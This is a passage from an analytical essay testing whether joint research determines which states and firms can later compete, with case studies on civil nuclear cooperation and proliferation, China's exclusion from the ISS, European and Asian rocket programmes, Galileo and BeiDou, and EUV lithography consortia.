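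Bleek's explanation that a missing factor can make cooperation look harmless is reasonable, but a missing factor can equally make it look dangerous. The lists of weapons programmes are another source of disagreement. One of the two lists Fuhrmann used includes Sweden, Taiwan, Romania and Yugoslavia, and the other omits them. There are only 15 to 20 programmes in all, so including or omitting a few can change the answer.

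### When the wish for a bomb comes first

The most important missing factor is whether governments already wanted nuclear weapons before they began to cooperate. A government that wants them has good reason to seek reactors, training and fuel. This *selection effect* can produce a correlation between cooperation and later weapons programmes even if nobody learns anything from the cooperation.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want nuclear weapons. Sixteen of those 20 seek a lot of civil cooperation, as do 24 of the other 80. Suppose also that cooperation has no effect on weapons programmes. Half the countries that want weapons start a programme, whether or not they have cooperated, and no other country does.

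| | Much cooperation | Little cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Want weapons | 8 of 16 start a programme | 2 of 4 start a programme |
| Do not want weapons | 0 of 24 | 0 of 56 |
| All countries | 8 of 40 (20 per cent) | 2 of 60 (3 per cent) |

A researcher who sees only the bottom row will find that countries with much cooperation are six times as likely to start a weapons programme. The top row correctly shows that cooperation makes no difference, but researchers usually lack the data for it because governments that want nuclear weapons rarely say so.

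Fuhrmann found that countries already pursuing weapons were more likely than others to receive civil nuclear technology. Libya, for instance, began seeking a bomb in 1970, according to one list of weapons programmes, and began nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union in 1975. Iraq made nuclear deals with France in 1974 and Italy in 1975. One list dates the start of its weapons programme to 1973 and the other to 1982, so whether the deals count as a consequence of the programme or a possible cause depends on which list is used.

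Suppliers choose their partners as well. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found little sign that concern about the spread of weapons guided their choices. His dissertation shows that suppliers favoured allies and countries that shared an enemy with them. A country with a dangerous enemy is more likely both to receive help and to want a bomb.

To address this problem, Fuhrmann estimated a second model in which cooperation and the pursuit of weapons could each affect the other. Cooperation still had a significant effect. But such a model can separate the two effects only if it includes factors that affect cooperation and don't otherwise affect the pursuit of weapons. One of the factors he used was whether a country was a rival of the United States or the Soviet Union, and rivalry with a superpower is an obvious reason to want nuclear weapons. The test therefore reduces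 the doubt about which caused which, but does not remove it.

Selection can also make cooperation look safer than it is, if suppliers refuse the countries they most distrust or if countries that rely on nuclear trade are less interested in weapons from the start. Miller considered both possibilities and found little evidence for either, though he could not rule them out. Researchers cannot assign reactors to countries at random, so statistical studies of this kind will probably never settle the matter.

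### Scientists who left: Yugoslavia

Hymans studied a single country and argued that cooperation can damage a weapons programme. He complained that most writers on the subject assume the recipient gains everything the supplier gives. But a fellowship that teaches a scientist something useful also introduces that scientist to foreign employers. Economists call the resulting loss of scientists a brain drain, and in the 1970s United Nations researchers described it as a "reverse transfer of technology".

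His argument uses three terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit), complain (voice) or put up with it (loyalty). Scientists with foreign ties give up more by staying loyal to a secret weapons project, because a scientist with an international reputation wants to keep publishing. Foreign ties also make it safer to complain, because a government hesitates to punish someone with famous friends abroad, and easier to leave.

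Yugoslavia never built a nuclear weapon, though it seems like a country that Atoms for Peace would have helped to do so. It already had a promising programme under Pavle Savić, who had worked with Irène Joliot-Curie in Paris, and a Norwegian expert who visited in 1952 thought that it lacked only money. Both sides in the Cold War then courted Yugoslavia. The Soviet Union built a research reactor at Vinča, near Belgrade, and helped with a smaller one for training. The United States supplied a third reactor and $150,000 worth of equipment for extracting plutonium. Norwegian engineers taught reprocessing from 1962, and in 1966 the staff at Vinča separated their first small quantities of plutonium.

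By then the programme was already losing people. During the 1950s, 440 scientists trained abroad. Most returned, but many of the best did not, partly because those who came back seldom got good jobs. One scientist left Vinča in 1948 after quarrelling with Savić, returned to full-time work at the University of Belgrade, and advised his best students to leave the country while they were young. Several, including his son, did so on foreign scholarships. By 1961 six of the seven men who had led the main institutes in the first decade had resigned, and four had emigrated. Britain had faced a milder version of this problem in 1945, when its scientists in Montreal hesitated to work for the government at home, but it had a director they trusted.

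Others stayed and resisted. Ivan Supek, the founding director of the institute in Zagreb, wanted to keep his staff out of weapons work and spent years opposing the government's nuclear plans. He used his international fame to make himself hard to remove. In Norway, Dragoslav Popović had published measurements on uranium-235 that the nuclear powers had kept secret. He sounds like the kind of visitor that critics of Atoms for Peace worry about, but after returning to Vinča he became the IAEA's director of safeguards in 1961, responsible for checking that countries did not divert civil material to weapons.

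A few weeks after India's nuclear test in 1974, President Tito ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Ivo Slaus, the acting director of the Zagreb institute, thought the order was either megalomania or a bluff. He outwardly agreed, and less than a month later left for a long-planned research visit to the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. The project made essentially no progress before Tito died in 1980, and it ended in 1987.

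Hymans names bad management as the main reason for the Yugoslav programme's failure and argues only that foreign ties made the decline faster and harder to reverse. Even that is hard to establish, because other events also hurt the programme. In 1961 an order apparently from Tito stopped discussions of a reactor for making bomb-grade plutonium, and in 1966 the government halved the programme's budget. Yugoslavia also opened its borders in the mid-1960s, and workers of every kind left. Many of the scientists would probably have left even without foreign contacts, although those contacts made it easier to continue their careers abroad.

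Hymans expects the effect to be strongest in small, poorly managed programmes and weak in countries such as India and China. China's experience fits, since Wang Ganchang and others came home from the joint institute at Dubna and worked on the Chinese bomb. A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company before he took centrifuge technology home to Pakistan, and one such returning scientist may matter more than hundreds who stay away. Still, Yugoslavia's experience is a reason not to assume that countries keep the experts they train. A country can send people abroad, receive everything its partners promised, and end up with fewer experts than it would otherwise have had.

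### What a country can do and what it wants

Starting a weapons programme is a decision, so studies that count programme starts mostly measure intention, whereas the claim that joint research decides who can compete later is about capability. Fuhrmann thinks cooperation affects both, because a country with trained people and working equipment is tempted to see what else it could do with them. But even if his 11 per cent figure is right, it could come from temptation alone, lower costs alone, or both. His results for acquiring weapons have the same problem, since most of the countries in the comparison never tried to get them.

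A better test of capability is to look only at countries that did try. Miller did this for the 17 that had pursued nuclear weapons since 1954:

| | Acquired nuclear weapons | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Energy programme | France, India, Pakistan, South Africa | Argentina, Brazil, Iran, South Korea, Taiwan |
| No energy programme | China, Israel, North Korea | Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, Syria |

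Four of the nine countries with energy programmes succeeded (44 per cent), against three of the eight without (38 per cent). The gap is small, and there are so few countries that reclassifying one can change the result. North Korea is hard to classify because a foreign consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there. If it is counted among the countries with energy programmes, the success rates become 50 per cent with and 29 per cent without. If it stays in the group without them and Bleek's list of weapons programmes is used, that group has the higher success rate.

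Miller accepts that running power reactors adds to a country's technical ability, but argues that it also makes a weapons programme easier to detect and more expensive to continue. American intelligence agencies underestimated the weapons programmes of countries without power reactors in about half of the assessments he examined, compared with 15 per cent for countries with them. Countries with nuclear energy programmes also faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which they were pursuing weapons, compared with 9 per cent for the others.

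Sanctions are a serious threat to a country that imports its nuclear fuel. In 1977, most Taiwanese officials at a meeting about American demands thought Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons, but it came to depend on American technology and gave up the idea. A partner can therefore increase a country's knowledge while reducing its freedom to use it. If the two effects are about equal, a study of which countries build weapons will find no effect of cooperation.

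Enrichment and reprocessing plants are more direct evidence of capability, because a country that has them can make material for a bomb whether or not it wants one. Miller cites data on 21 countries that developed such plants without acquiring weapons, including Japan, Germany, Canada and Yugoslavia. Fifteen of the 21 had energy programmes. Civil nuclear work and the ability to make a bomb evidently go together. But rich industrial countries are more likely to have both, so the causation premise is no better supported here.

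Miller's bottom row doesn't show that countries can build a bomb without foreign help, either. China had learned from the Soviet Union, France helped Israel build its reactor and reprocessing plant, and the Soviet Union gave North Korea a research reactor and trained more than 300 of its nuclear scientists. But Libya and Iraq also had foreign help and failed. Foreign help was so common among countries that wanted the bomb that it does little to explain which of them succeeded.

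## Space: states left out that built their own

Space stations test the necessity premise more clearly than nuclear weapons do, because it is clear who was left out. The International Space Station (ISS) has a fixed list of partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states. China wanted to join but could not, and it has had its own station since 2021.

### The partnership and the country outside it

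China first put an astronaut into orbit in October 2003. Johnson-Freese's *Space Wei Qi* describes the 21-hour flight as a move in a long geopolitical game. At about that time, the United States turned down China's attempt to join the ISS, according to Physics Today's *Ban on US-China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA*. China Daily (2004) reported that Johnson-Freese told a conference in Florida that year that the Chinese had even fitted their Shenzhou spacecraft with a docking ring for the station. In June 2010, a NASA spokesman was still denying that the partners had invited China, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *China not invited to party at International Space Station, says NASA*.

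Congress wrote the refusal to work with China into law in 2011 through the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, the congressman behind it. A NASA notice quoted in UC Merced's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA)* extended the ban to subcontractors and to projects in which no money changes hands. The version before Congress in January 2026 forbids NASA and the White House science office to spend money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China", or to host official Chinese visitors at NASA sites. The ban does not apply if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involves no officials implicated in human rights abuses.

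In a letter reprinted in NASA Watch's *China as a New ISS Partner*, Wolf told NASA that the United States had "no business cooperating with the PLA", the Chinese military, to help develop its space programme. He evidently accepted the premise that joint work transfers knowledge, since there would otherwise be little point in banning it. The ban has not stopped all contact. In May 2026 the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* identified hundreds of NASA-supported publications that may have breached it, though writing a scientific paper together involves far less cooperation than sharing a spacecraft.

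In 1992, Chinese leaders approved a crewed space programme that was to end in a space station, a year before the United States and Russia agreed to build one together. The partners in that joint station had left China out years before the Wolf Amendment passed in 2011. The amendment therefore does not explain why China set out to build its own station, Tiangong, though it is often blamed for it.

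China launched Tiangong's core module in April 2021, sent the first crew in June and added two laboratory modules in 2022. On 25 November 2026 it launched a Pakistani astronaut, Muhammad Zeeshan Ali, who was to become the first foreigner aboard. By then China had sent 31 of its own astronauts into space, according to Xinhua's *China launches Shenzhou-24 spaceship to Tiangong space station with first foreign astronaut* (2026). China, which the ISS partners refused a place on their station, can now offer other countries places on Tiangong.

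The partners' own record is mixed:

| | Part in the ISS | Can launch crews in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead partner | Yes |
| Russia | Core modules and transport | Yes |
| European states | Columbus laboratory and cargo ships | No |
| Japan | Kibo laboratory and cargo ships | No |
| Canada | Robotic arm | No |
| China | None | Yes |

The United States and the Soviet Union had both been launching people since 1961, so no country learned to launch crews by joining the ISS. The United States even lost the ability for a time, and bought seats on Russian spacecraft between the last space shuttle flight in 2011 and the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Dragon capsule in 2020.

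Japan, Canada and Europe are weak evidence that joint research fails to prepare its members, because they mostly did not try to launch crews. Europe began a small crewed spaceplane, Hermes, in the 1980s but dropped it in the early 1990s as its cost rose. The partners still learned a good deal from the work they did. Japan built a cargo ship that could fly itself to within reach of the station's robotic arm, and European companies later built the module that powers and propels NASA's Orion capsule. But the partners received seats for their astronauts in exchange for hardware and services, which removed the main reason to build a crew capsule. Johnson-Freese told SpaceNews that China had "leapfrogged" India and Japan in space technology, although Japan was in the partnership.

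### How much of it was Russian?

China had begun with help from Russia, whose space industry was desperately short of money in the 1990s and willing to sell. Furniss reported in 1996 the sale of a life-support system for a space station and a plan to train Chinese pilots for flights to Mir, the Russian station. Flight International put the first training contract at $1 million.

No Chinese astronaut flew to Mir, but two candidates, Wu Jie and Li Qinglong, trained at Star City, the Russian centre near Moscow, from November 1996 until late 1997. NBC News' *The China-Russia space connection* reports that 15 other Chinese specialists went with them. Wu and Li became the chief instructors of China's own training programme, according to Energy Daily. The programme could then pass on what a few people had learned in Russia, much as the trained steel plants had drawn on their Soviet teachers.

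How much hardware China bought is disputed. The Cox Report, a 1999 congressional study of Chinese technology gathering, mentioned whole Soyuz capsules. Phillip Clark, a British specialist, called that "garbage" in an interview with SpaceWar. He thought China had bought a docking system, life-support equipment and a pressure suit, then copied, adapted or improved them. Clark had the better argument, since Shenzhou shares Soyuz's general layout but is larger, and its front section could keep operating in orbit after the crew returned to Earth. Jamestown Foundation's *Shenzhou and China's Space Odyssey* also describes a mix of purchases, copying and Chinese changes.

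The station also showed Russian influence. Smithsonian Magazine's *Inside Shenzhou Central*, based on a visit to the Chinese astronaut centre in about 2007, describes a station mock-up that looked like a Soviet Salyut of the 1970s. The staff had just finished a 62-day life-support test inside the mock-up.

China was left out of the ISS, but it bought spaceflight equipment and lessons from Russia. That is enough to refute the necessity premise for the ISS. China's substitute was also more independent of the joint project than the Soviet Union's had been. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets information from inside the joint bomb project, while what Russia sold China came from the Soviet national programme and would have existed without the ISS.

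China's success is much weaker evidence of what a state could do with no teacher at all. If Russia had also refused to help, Chinese engineers would have had to learn docking and life support from their own failures, some of which could have killed crews. China was lucky that Russia, one of only two countries with this expertise, was nearly bankrupt when China wanted to learn. Even so, China launched Tiangong's first module 24 years after the Star City course began, and the Russian purchases cannot account for most of what Chinese engineers did in that time.

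### What exclusion cost in time

People have lived on the ISS since November 2000, and the first crew entered China's Tiangong station in June 2021. Exclusion from the ISS does not explain all of that twenty-year gap, because China had not yet launched anyone into space in 2000.

A better estimate supposes that the partners had admitted China in 2003. China first docked a spacecraft in 2011 and first docked one with a crew in 2012, so it could have begun taking its own crews to the ISS in about 2012. Exclusion therefore delayed its access to a permanently crewed station by roughly nine years, or a few more if its astronauts could have travelled earlier as passengers. In the meantime China used two small temporary laboratories, where the longest stay was about a month, so it mainly missed out on experience of long flights.

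The delay to China's ability to build a station was probably shorter. In about 2013, Physics Today reported that China planned to launch the first module in 2018 and complete the station around 2020. The module launched about three years late, and the station was completed about two years late. Most of that delay has an obvious cause unrelated to the ISS. The heavy rocket that China needed for the modules failed in July 2017 and did not fly again until December 2019. American partners would have been very unlikely to help fix a large Chinese rocket.

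Joining the ISS might even have delayed a Chinese station. Europe and Japan have spent decades paying for their parts of the ISS, and neither has a station of its own. A reasonable estimate of the delay caused by exclusion therefore ranges from zero to about nine years, depending on whether one measures the ability to build a station or experience of living on one.

China opened Tiangong while the ISS, which its partners expect to retire in about 2030, was still in use. Taking part in the ISS gave its members a head start in long-duration flight, but in practice a country could compete without it.

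### Intelsat and the rocket that Europe built

The United States tried to limit what its allies could do in space long before it excluded China. In 1964 it led the creation of Intelsat, a consortium that owned and ran a single worldwide system of communications satellites (some people now suggest it as a model for a joint AI programme). Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system. In an essay published by NASA (2006), the historian John Krige shows how American officials used Intelsat and control over rockets to keep the American lead.

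By 1967 Intelsat had 56 members, but the American representative, a private company called Comsat, held 54 per cent of the vote. The founding agreements guaranteed that the American share would not fall below half. American companies also got most of the work. By the early 1970s, Intelsat was spending 92 per cent of its money in the United States, which had supplied about 52 per cent of its capital.

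Two presidential directives limited what the allies could learn. The first, in 1964, barred any help with France's nuclear missiles, including joint research. This affected space launchers too, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. The second, in 1965, required agencies to withhold help, including launches, that would encourage communications satellites outside Intelsat. Krige points out that the second directive extended a military restriction to protect American business as well.

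US officials were quite open about this reasoning within the government. The Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House memorandum from November of that year, observed that no nation could set up a regional satellite system without launch services, and that launch services were "the one area" where the United States could protect Intelsat. The memorandum opposed launching even a Canadian domestic satellite without safeguards, because France would ask for the same.

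France and Germany were building an experimental communications satellite called Symphonie. NASA had just offered to launch it on the condition that it stayed experimental. A French official told American diplomats that he was pleased with the offer but regretted that "experimental" was defined so narrowly, because the definition seemed to exclude regular government traffic. The United States launched two Symphonie satellites on that condition, in 1974 and 1975.

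Europe already had a joint launcher programme, the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO). Britain supplied a first stage from a cancelled missile, France the second stage, Germany the third, and Italy a test satellite. The partners kept the interfaces between the stages simple so that little technology would pass between countries. ELDO's central staff had no power to make the stages work together. The estimated cost rose from about $200 million to more than $400 million by 1966, and ELDO never put a satellite into orbit.

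In ELDO's joint research, each country learned to build its own stage, but none learned system integration, which was the most important task and the skill that Dassault and Airbus later fought over. Britain paid nearly 39 per cent of the budget and built the stage that worked best, then lost interest in launchers. In the two-by-two test, Britain took part but did not compete, largely by choice.

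States can use joint research to keep a partner from developing a rival technology, rather than to prepare it to compete. When ELDO nearly collapsed in 1966, some American officials wanted to rescue it by sharing rocket technology, including experience with the hydrogen-fuelled Centaur upper stage. One of their arguments was that a multinational civilian rocket would use up engineers and money that France might otherwise spend on missiles. NASA's head, James Webb, pointed out that hydrogen fuel was of little use to the French missile force anyway. Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international work, thought that selling launches would "remove some incentive for independent foreign development of boosters".

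Another NASA official, Richard Barnes, proposed a narrower rule, under which the United States would withhold only a few critical items that would directly benefit a country's national rocket programme and that the country could not get in comparable form elsewhere. This comes close to using the necessity premise as a test for export controls. But by the summer of 1967 the officials who wanted wider restrictions had won.

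After the first Moon landing, NASA made another offer. Europe could join the space shuttle programme if it paid at least a tenth of the development cost, then estimated at $10 billion. The chief European negotiator, Théodore Lefèvre, noted that this share was roughly what a European launcher would cost. The Europeans could hardly afford both, and they did not trust American promises to launch commercial satellites. In 1973 they settled on a German-led laboratory to fit inside the shuttle and a new French-led rocket, Ariane.

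Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979 (Association Amicale des Anciens du CNES, 2021). By the early 1990s it was carrying more than half of the world's commercial satellites. The American restrictions had helped create the competitor they were supposed to prevent, but France also wanted an independent launcher for national pride and strategy, and probably would have pressed for one without the restrictions.

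France could lead the Ariane programme because it had already built a launcher alone. Its Diamant rocket, which grew out of its missile programme, put a satellite into orbit in November 1965. The French space agency took charge of the whole Ariane vehicle, and France paid more than 60 per cent of the cost, so the programme avoided ELDO's worst fault. Ariane was still a joint project, and the smaller countries that made parts for it probably could not have built a launcher alone. But Europe was able to compete with the American programme without taking part in it.

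### Japan's licence and South Korea's sealed stage

Japan first accepted dependence on the United States, then worked its way out of it. Krige notes that American critics of cooperation feared allies would do this, accepting unequal terms so that they could compete better later. In 1969 the United States agreed to let its companies license Thor-Delta rocket technology to Japan. The resulting N-I rocket first flew in 1975, and the larger N-II followed in 1981. Some components came sealed, and Japan could not launch satellites for other countries without American consent.

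Japanese engineers replaced the American technology in steps. The H-I of 1986 combined an American-designed first stage with a Japanese hydrogen-fuelled upper stage and guidance system. The H-II, which first flew in February 1994, used Japanese technology throughout, so Japan could finally sell launches as it liked. Even with its own technology, Japan struggled to compete in the launch market, because the H-II was very expensive and found few customers. Failures in 1998 and 1999 ended its use.

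South Korea had much less to work with. It approached the United States first, then signed a space technology agreement with Russia in 2004, according to Arms Control Today's *South Korea Attempts First Space Launch*. The Russian company Khrunichev built the liquid-fuelled first stage of the rocket, Naro-1, and South Korea built the smaller solid-fuelled second stage. The first stage was a version of the booster for Russia's new Angara rocket, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *South-Korea's KSLV launch vehicle*. Naro-1 failed in 2009 and 2010 and reached orbit in January 2013.

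South Korean engineers learned of the Russian technology only at the level of "hearsay", according to Asia Business Daily's *Heading Barehanded*. The state's rocket institute says its engineers once sketched the engines on display at a Washington museum because nobody would teach them, according to the same newspaper's *KARI Releases Retrospective Video on Major Development Processes*. These accounts celebrate a national achievement, which gives the people telling them a strong reason to play down foreign help. The institute did pay for some Russian training, and its staff took part in three launch campaigns with experienced Russian crews.

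South Korea developed the engines and stages of its next rocket, Nuri, at home. Janes' *South Korea launches first domestically developed space launch vehicle* reported that Nuri's first flight, in October 2021, failed to put a dummy satellite into orbit. The second flight succeeded in June 2022.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a foreign supplier | 1969 | 2004 |
| What the supplier provided | Licences to build much of the rocket, with some sealed parts | A complete first stage, with little of its technology |
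| First satellite launched with the supplier's help | 1975 | 2013 |
| First satellite launched on the later domestic rocket | 1994 | 2022 |
| Years from agreement to domestic rocket | 25 | 18 |

Japan's licence gave it a working rocket sooner, in six years against South Korea's nine, but not a fully domestic one. The comparison is rough, because the H-II could lift several times as much as Nuri, and South Korean engineers had decades of published work and far better computers. The licence may also have slowed Japan a little, since a country with a reliable American design has less reason to hurry.

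Both countries had built rockets of their own before flying one with foreign help. A University of Tokyo team put Japan's first satellite into orbit on a small solid-fuelled rocket in February 1970, five years before the N-I flew. South Korea had flown a small liquid-fuelled research rocket in 2002. Both governments also kept funding development after the first foreign-assisted launches, which allowed them to retain expertise. In July 2025 South Korea's institute agreed to transfer the full technology of Nuri to Hanwha (2025), so a private company will hold knowledge that had been concentrated in a state laboratory.

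### Galileo and BeiDou

China did join one large Western space project, agreeing in 2003 to contribute €200 million to Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system. A receiver finds its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. A timing error of a billionth of a second puts the position off by about 30 centimetres, so the satellites' atomic clocks are among the most important parts of the system.

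European governments kept China away from Galileo's encrypted service for public authorities and gave it little say in how the programme was run. After the European Union decided in 2007 to pay for the system with public money, Chinese companies were even less likely to get important work. China meanwhile developed its own navigation system, BeiDou, using some rubidium clocks from a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo. BeiDou began serving the Asia-Pacific region in 2012, four years before Galileo began its first services in 2016. BeiDou extended its service to the whole world in 2020.

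Joining Galileo in 2003 cannot explain why China had a competing navigation programme, because it had already launched two experimental BeiDou satellites in 2000. But it may help to explain how the programme improved. The first BeiDou satellites used a cumbersome method that required the user's equipment to send a signal back. During its years in Galileo, China switched to a design, used from 2007, in which receivers only need to pick up signals, as with Galileo and the American GPS.

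The clocks are the clearest sign of European help, but China bought them from a supplier and did not need to join Galileo to learn that it needed good clocks. Its engineers later made their own for the global system. Everyone had known from GPS since the 1980s that receivers could work by only listening for signals. Joining Galileo probably saved China some time, but China was already building a competing system when the Europeans admitted it.

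## Chipmaking: research consortia that decided who could compete

China bought European atomic clocks for its early navigation satellites and later made its own. It has had far more trouble replacing the machines that print the smallest features on computer chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In 1999 ASML joined an American research consortium that was developing the technology. Nikon of Japan, then the largest maker of chip-printing machines, had been negotiating to use the consortium's results but never got a licence, and it sells no EUV machines today. The two companies' histories are the best case for the claim that joint research decides who can compete later.

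### Printing with light that air absorbs

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The chipmaker then washes away part of the coating, etches what lies beneath, and repeats the process for dozens of layers. The smallest feature the machine can print is roughly

*k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and *k* depends on how well the chipmaker runs the rest of the process. The best machines before EUV used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and an aperture of 1.35. If *k* is 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and even with a smaller aperture of 0.33 it brings the figure down to about 12. Chipmakers can get finer patterns from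 DUV machines by printing the same layer several times, but this costs more and leaves more room for error.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Each mirror has dozens of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects at most about 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten mirrors. If a competitor's mirrors reflected 60 per cent, only 0.6 per cent would be left, and its machine would need a much stronger light source to print wafers at the same speed.

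No single company knows how to do all of this. Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf the lasers, both in Germany, and Cymer in San Diego developed the light source. ASML integrates the system.

### Who got into the EUV LLC

American work on EUV lithography began in government laboratories in the late 1980s, as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. When budgets shrank, American chip companies worried that the technology would be lost, according to *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a report for Congress. Semiconductor Digest reported that Congress declined to fund further work. Intel looked for partners for at least six months, according to *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question* (Dunn), and in 1997 it formed a company called the EUV LLC with Motorola and AMD.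 The three companies agreed to pay three national laboratories (Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley) about $250 million over three years. The programme ran for six years, according to *EUV LLC* (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008).

The chip companies also needed a manufacturer to turn the research into machines they could buy. Nikon had 50 per cent of the world market for steppers, which expose a wafer one small area at a time. Canon had 29 per cent, ASML had 10 per cent, and the American makers together had less than 10 per cent. Nikon was therefore an obvious partner, and Intel listed both Nikon and ASML among the consortium's supporters when it announced the programme.

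Critics in the United States objected that Nikon would use taxpayer-funded technology to drive the American stepper makers out of business. Supporters replied that the chip companies were paying for the work and could choose the best manufacturer. As Schacht and McLoughlin explain, the law did not exclude foreign companies, but it required the laboratories to give preference to businesses that would manufacture in the United States.

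These political objections are the usual explanation for Nikon's failure to get a licence. ASML was smaller, and few Americans thought of the Netherlands as an industrial rival. ASML reportedly promised to do research in the United States and buy many of its parts there. *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (Photonics Online, June 1999) announced the contract. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, an American stepper maker that had supported the consortium.

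Members and laboratories evidently learned from each other. Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background* reports that Intel trained laboratory researchers in its confidential methods for reducing risk. By 2001 the laboratories had a prototype that could print full-size chip patterns. ASML delivered its first experimental machines to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers began using its EUV machines for mass production in about 2019.

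### Would ASML have won anyway?

ASML had already invested substantially in EUV by January 1998, before it joined the consortium. Schacht and McLoughlin did not consider Nikon or Canon leaders in the technology at that time. The company that got in was therefore already more committed to EUV than the one that was kept out, which is a common problem for the claim that joint research decides who can compete later. However, Tech Monitor reported that ASML was also working on electron-beam and ion-beam lithography when it joined.

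Japan did its own EUV research. Hiroo Kinoshita of the telephone company NTT presented some of the first EUV images in 1986. Japanese companies later formed their own consortium, EUVA, one of a dozen chip projects listed in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009). In the 2000s Canon and Nikon each built an experimental EUV machine for Japanese researchers, and Nikon's could print full-size patterns. Being excluded from the American programme therefore did not stop them from learning how to make one, but neither company turned its machine into a product. Nikon concentrated on DUV, and Canon later tried a cheaper method that stamps the pattern onto the wafer.

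Nikon and Canon also had plenty of time to catch up, because EUV took much longer to become useful than its backers expected. Intel and its partners hoped to have it in factories in the early 2000s. Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, predicted that ordinary optics would "hit a wall" at 130 nanometres in about ten years, but engineers kept improving DUV machines until they could print features less than a third of that size. The consortium's research ended more than fifteen years before EUV chips went on sale in any number. In that time, a competitor that kept spending could have erased whatever head start ASML had gained.

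ASML could keep spending because its customers helped to pay. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought 23 per cent of the company for €3.85 billion and promised another €1.38 billion for research, several times what the EUV LLC had agreed to pay the laboratories. ASML bought Cymer in 2013 and in 2016 paid €1 billion for almost a quarter of Zeiss's chip optics business. It had also been taking customers from Nikon and Canon with its non-EUV machines. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) called ASML a strong contender for world leadership before anyone was selling EUV machines.

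Membership in the consortium may partly explain the money, since Intel had worked with ASML there and knew what it could do. But by 2012 ASML was also the only company still seriously trying to sell EUV machines, so its customers had little choice. Membership probably saved ASML some work and hurt Nikon's prospects, but I doubt it would have produced a monopoly without Zeiss's mirrors and the customers' billions.

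The claim does worse still when applied to the companies that use the machines:

| | Part in the EUV LLC | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Founder | Mass-produced EUV chips from 2023 |
| AMD | Founder | Gave up its factories in 2009 |
| Motorola | Founder | Spun off its chip business in 2004 |
| TSMC | None | Mass-produced EUV chips from 2019 |
| Samsung | None | Mass-produced EUV chips from 2019 |

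TSMC and Samsung overtook the consortium's founders by buying ASML's machines and learning to use them. A chipmaker could compete this way without joining the consortium, as long as ASML was allowed to sell to it.

### Japan's VLSI project

American hostility to Nikon followed an earlier Japanese research consortium. In the 1970s, when Japanese chipmakers were well behind American ones, Japan's trade ministry brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba to develop very large-scale integrated circuits, or VLSI. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* puts the cost at about 70 billion yen over the first four years, from 1976, with 29 billion coming from the government. Sakakibara's *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* gives a total of 130 billion yen for 1975 to 1985, of which the government paid 22 per cent,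 also about 29 billion. The two sources therefore seem to differ only in how much of the companies' own spending they include.

About 100 researchers from the five companies and a government laboratory worked full time in one building, rented from NEC. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* describes how the laboratory's director, Yasuo Tarui, kept these competitors working together. He chose problems they all had, such as growing better crystals and printing finer patterns, and left out chip design, which was too close to the products they sold. This limited what the companies could learn about each other's products, but it gave them less reason to hide things.

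The project also helped companies outside the group of five. Nikon built a stepper for it, and Shoichiro Yoshida, who was in charge of the prototype and later became Nikon's president, called the company's success in the world market "a gift from this", according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Impressive Achievements in Microfabrication Equipment*. The American company GCA had about 90 per cent of the stepper market until the early 1980s. Nikon brought out its own stepper in 1980, and Canon followed in 1983. For a short time in the mid-1980s, Japanese companies made about half the world's semiconductors.

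Fujimura thinks the project worked so well partly because of its timing. The most promising product was DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, and the cost of making it depended heavily on lithography. The researchers could therefore concentrate on better machines without worrying much about how one step in the process affected the next.

Japan tried to repeat this success in the 1990s and 2000s with many more consortia, with disappointing results. The first phase of one project, ASET, produced 1,288 technical disclosures and 246 patent applications, but Fujimura found that the industry made little use of them. Most of the results were meant to improve manufacturing equipment, but the equipment makers had no direct role in running the research. Two other consortia, MIRAI and Selete, worked in the same building on the same new insulating materials, yet their researchers learned of each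 other's results only at open seminars and scientific meetings. One Selete engineer admitted that the leading companies were ahead of the consortium, which he saw as a fallback in case their own development failed.

Japanese chipmakers lost ground during these years even though they could take part in more joint research than before. In the two-by-two test, many of them count as participants that did not compete successfully. Unlike Canada with the atomic bomb, they tried to compete.

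### Sematech

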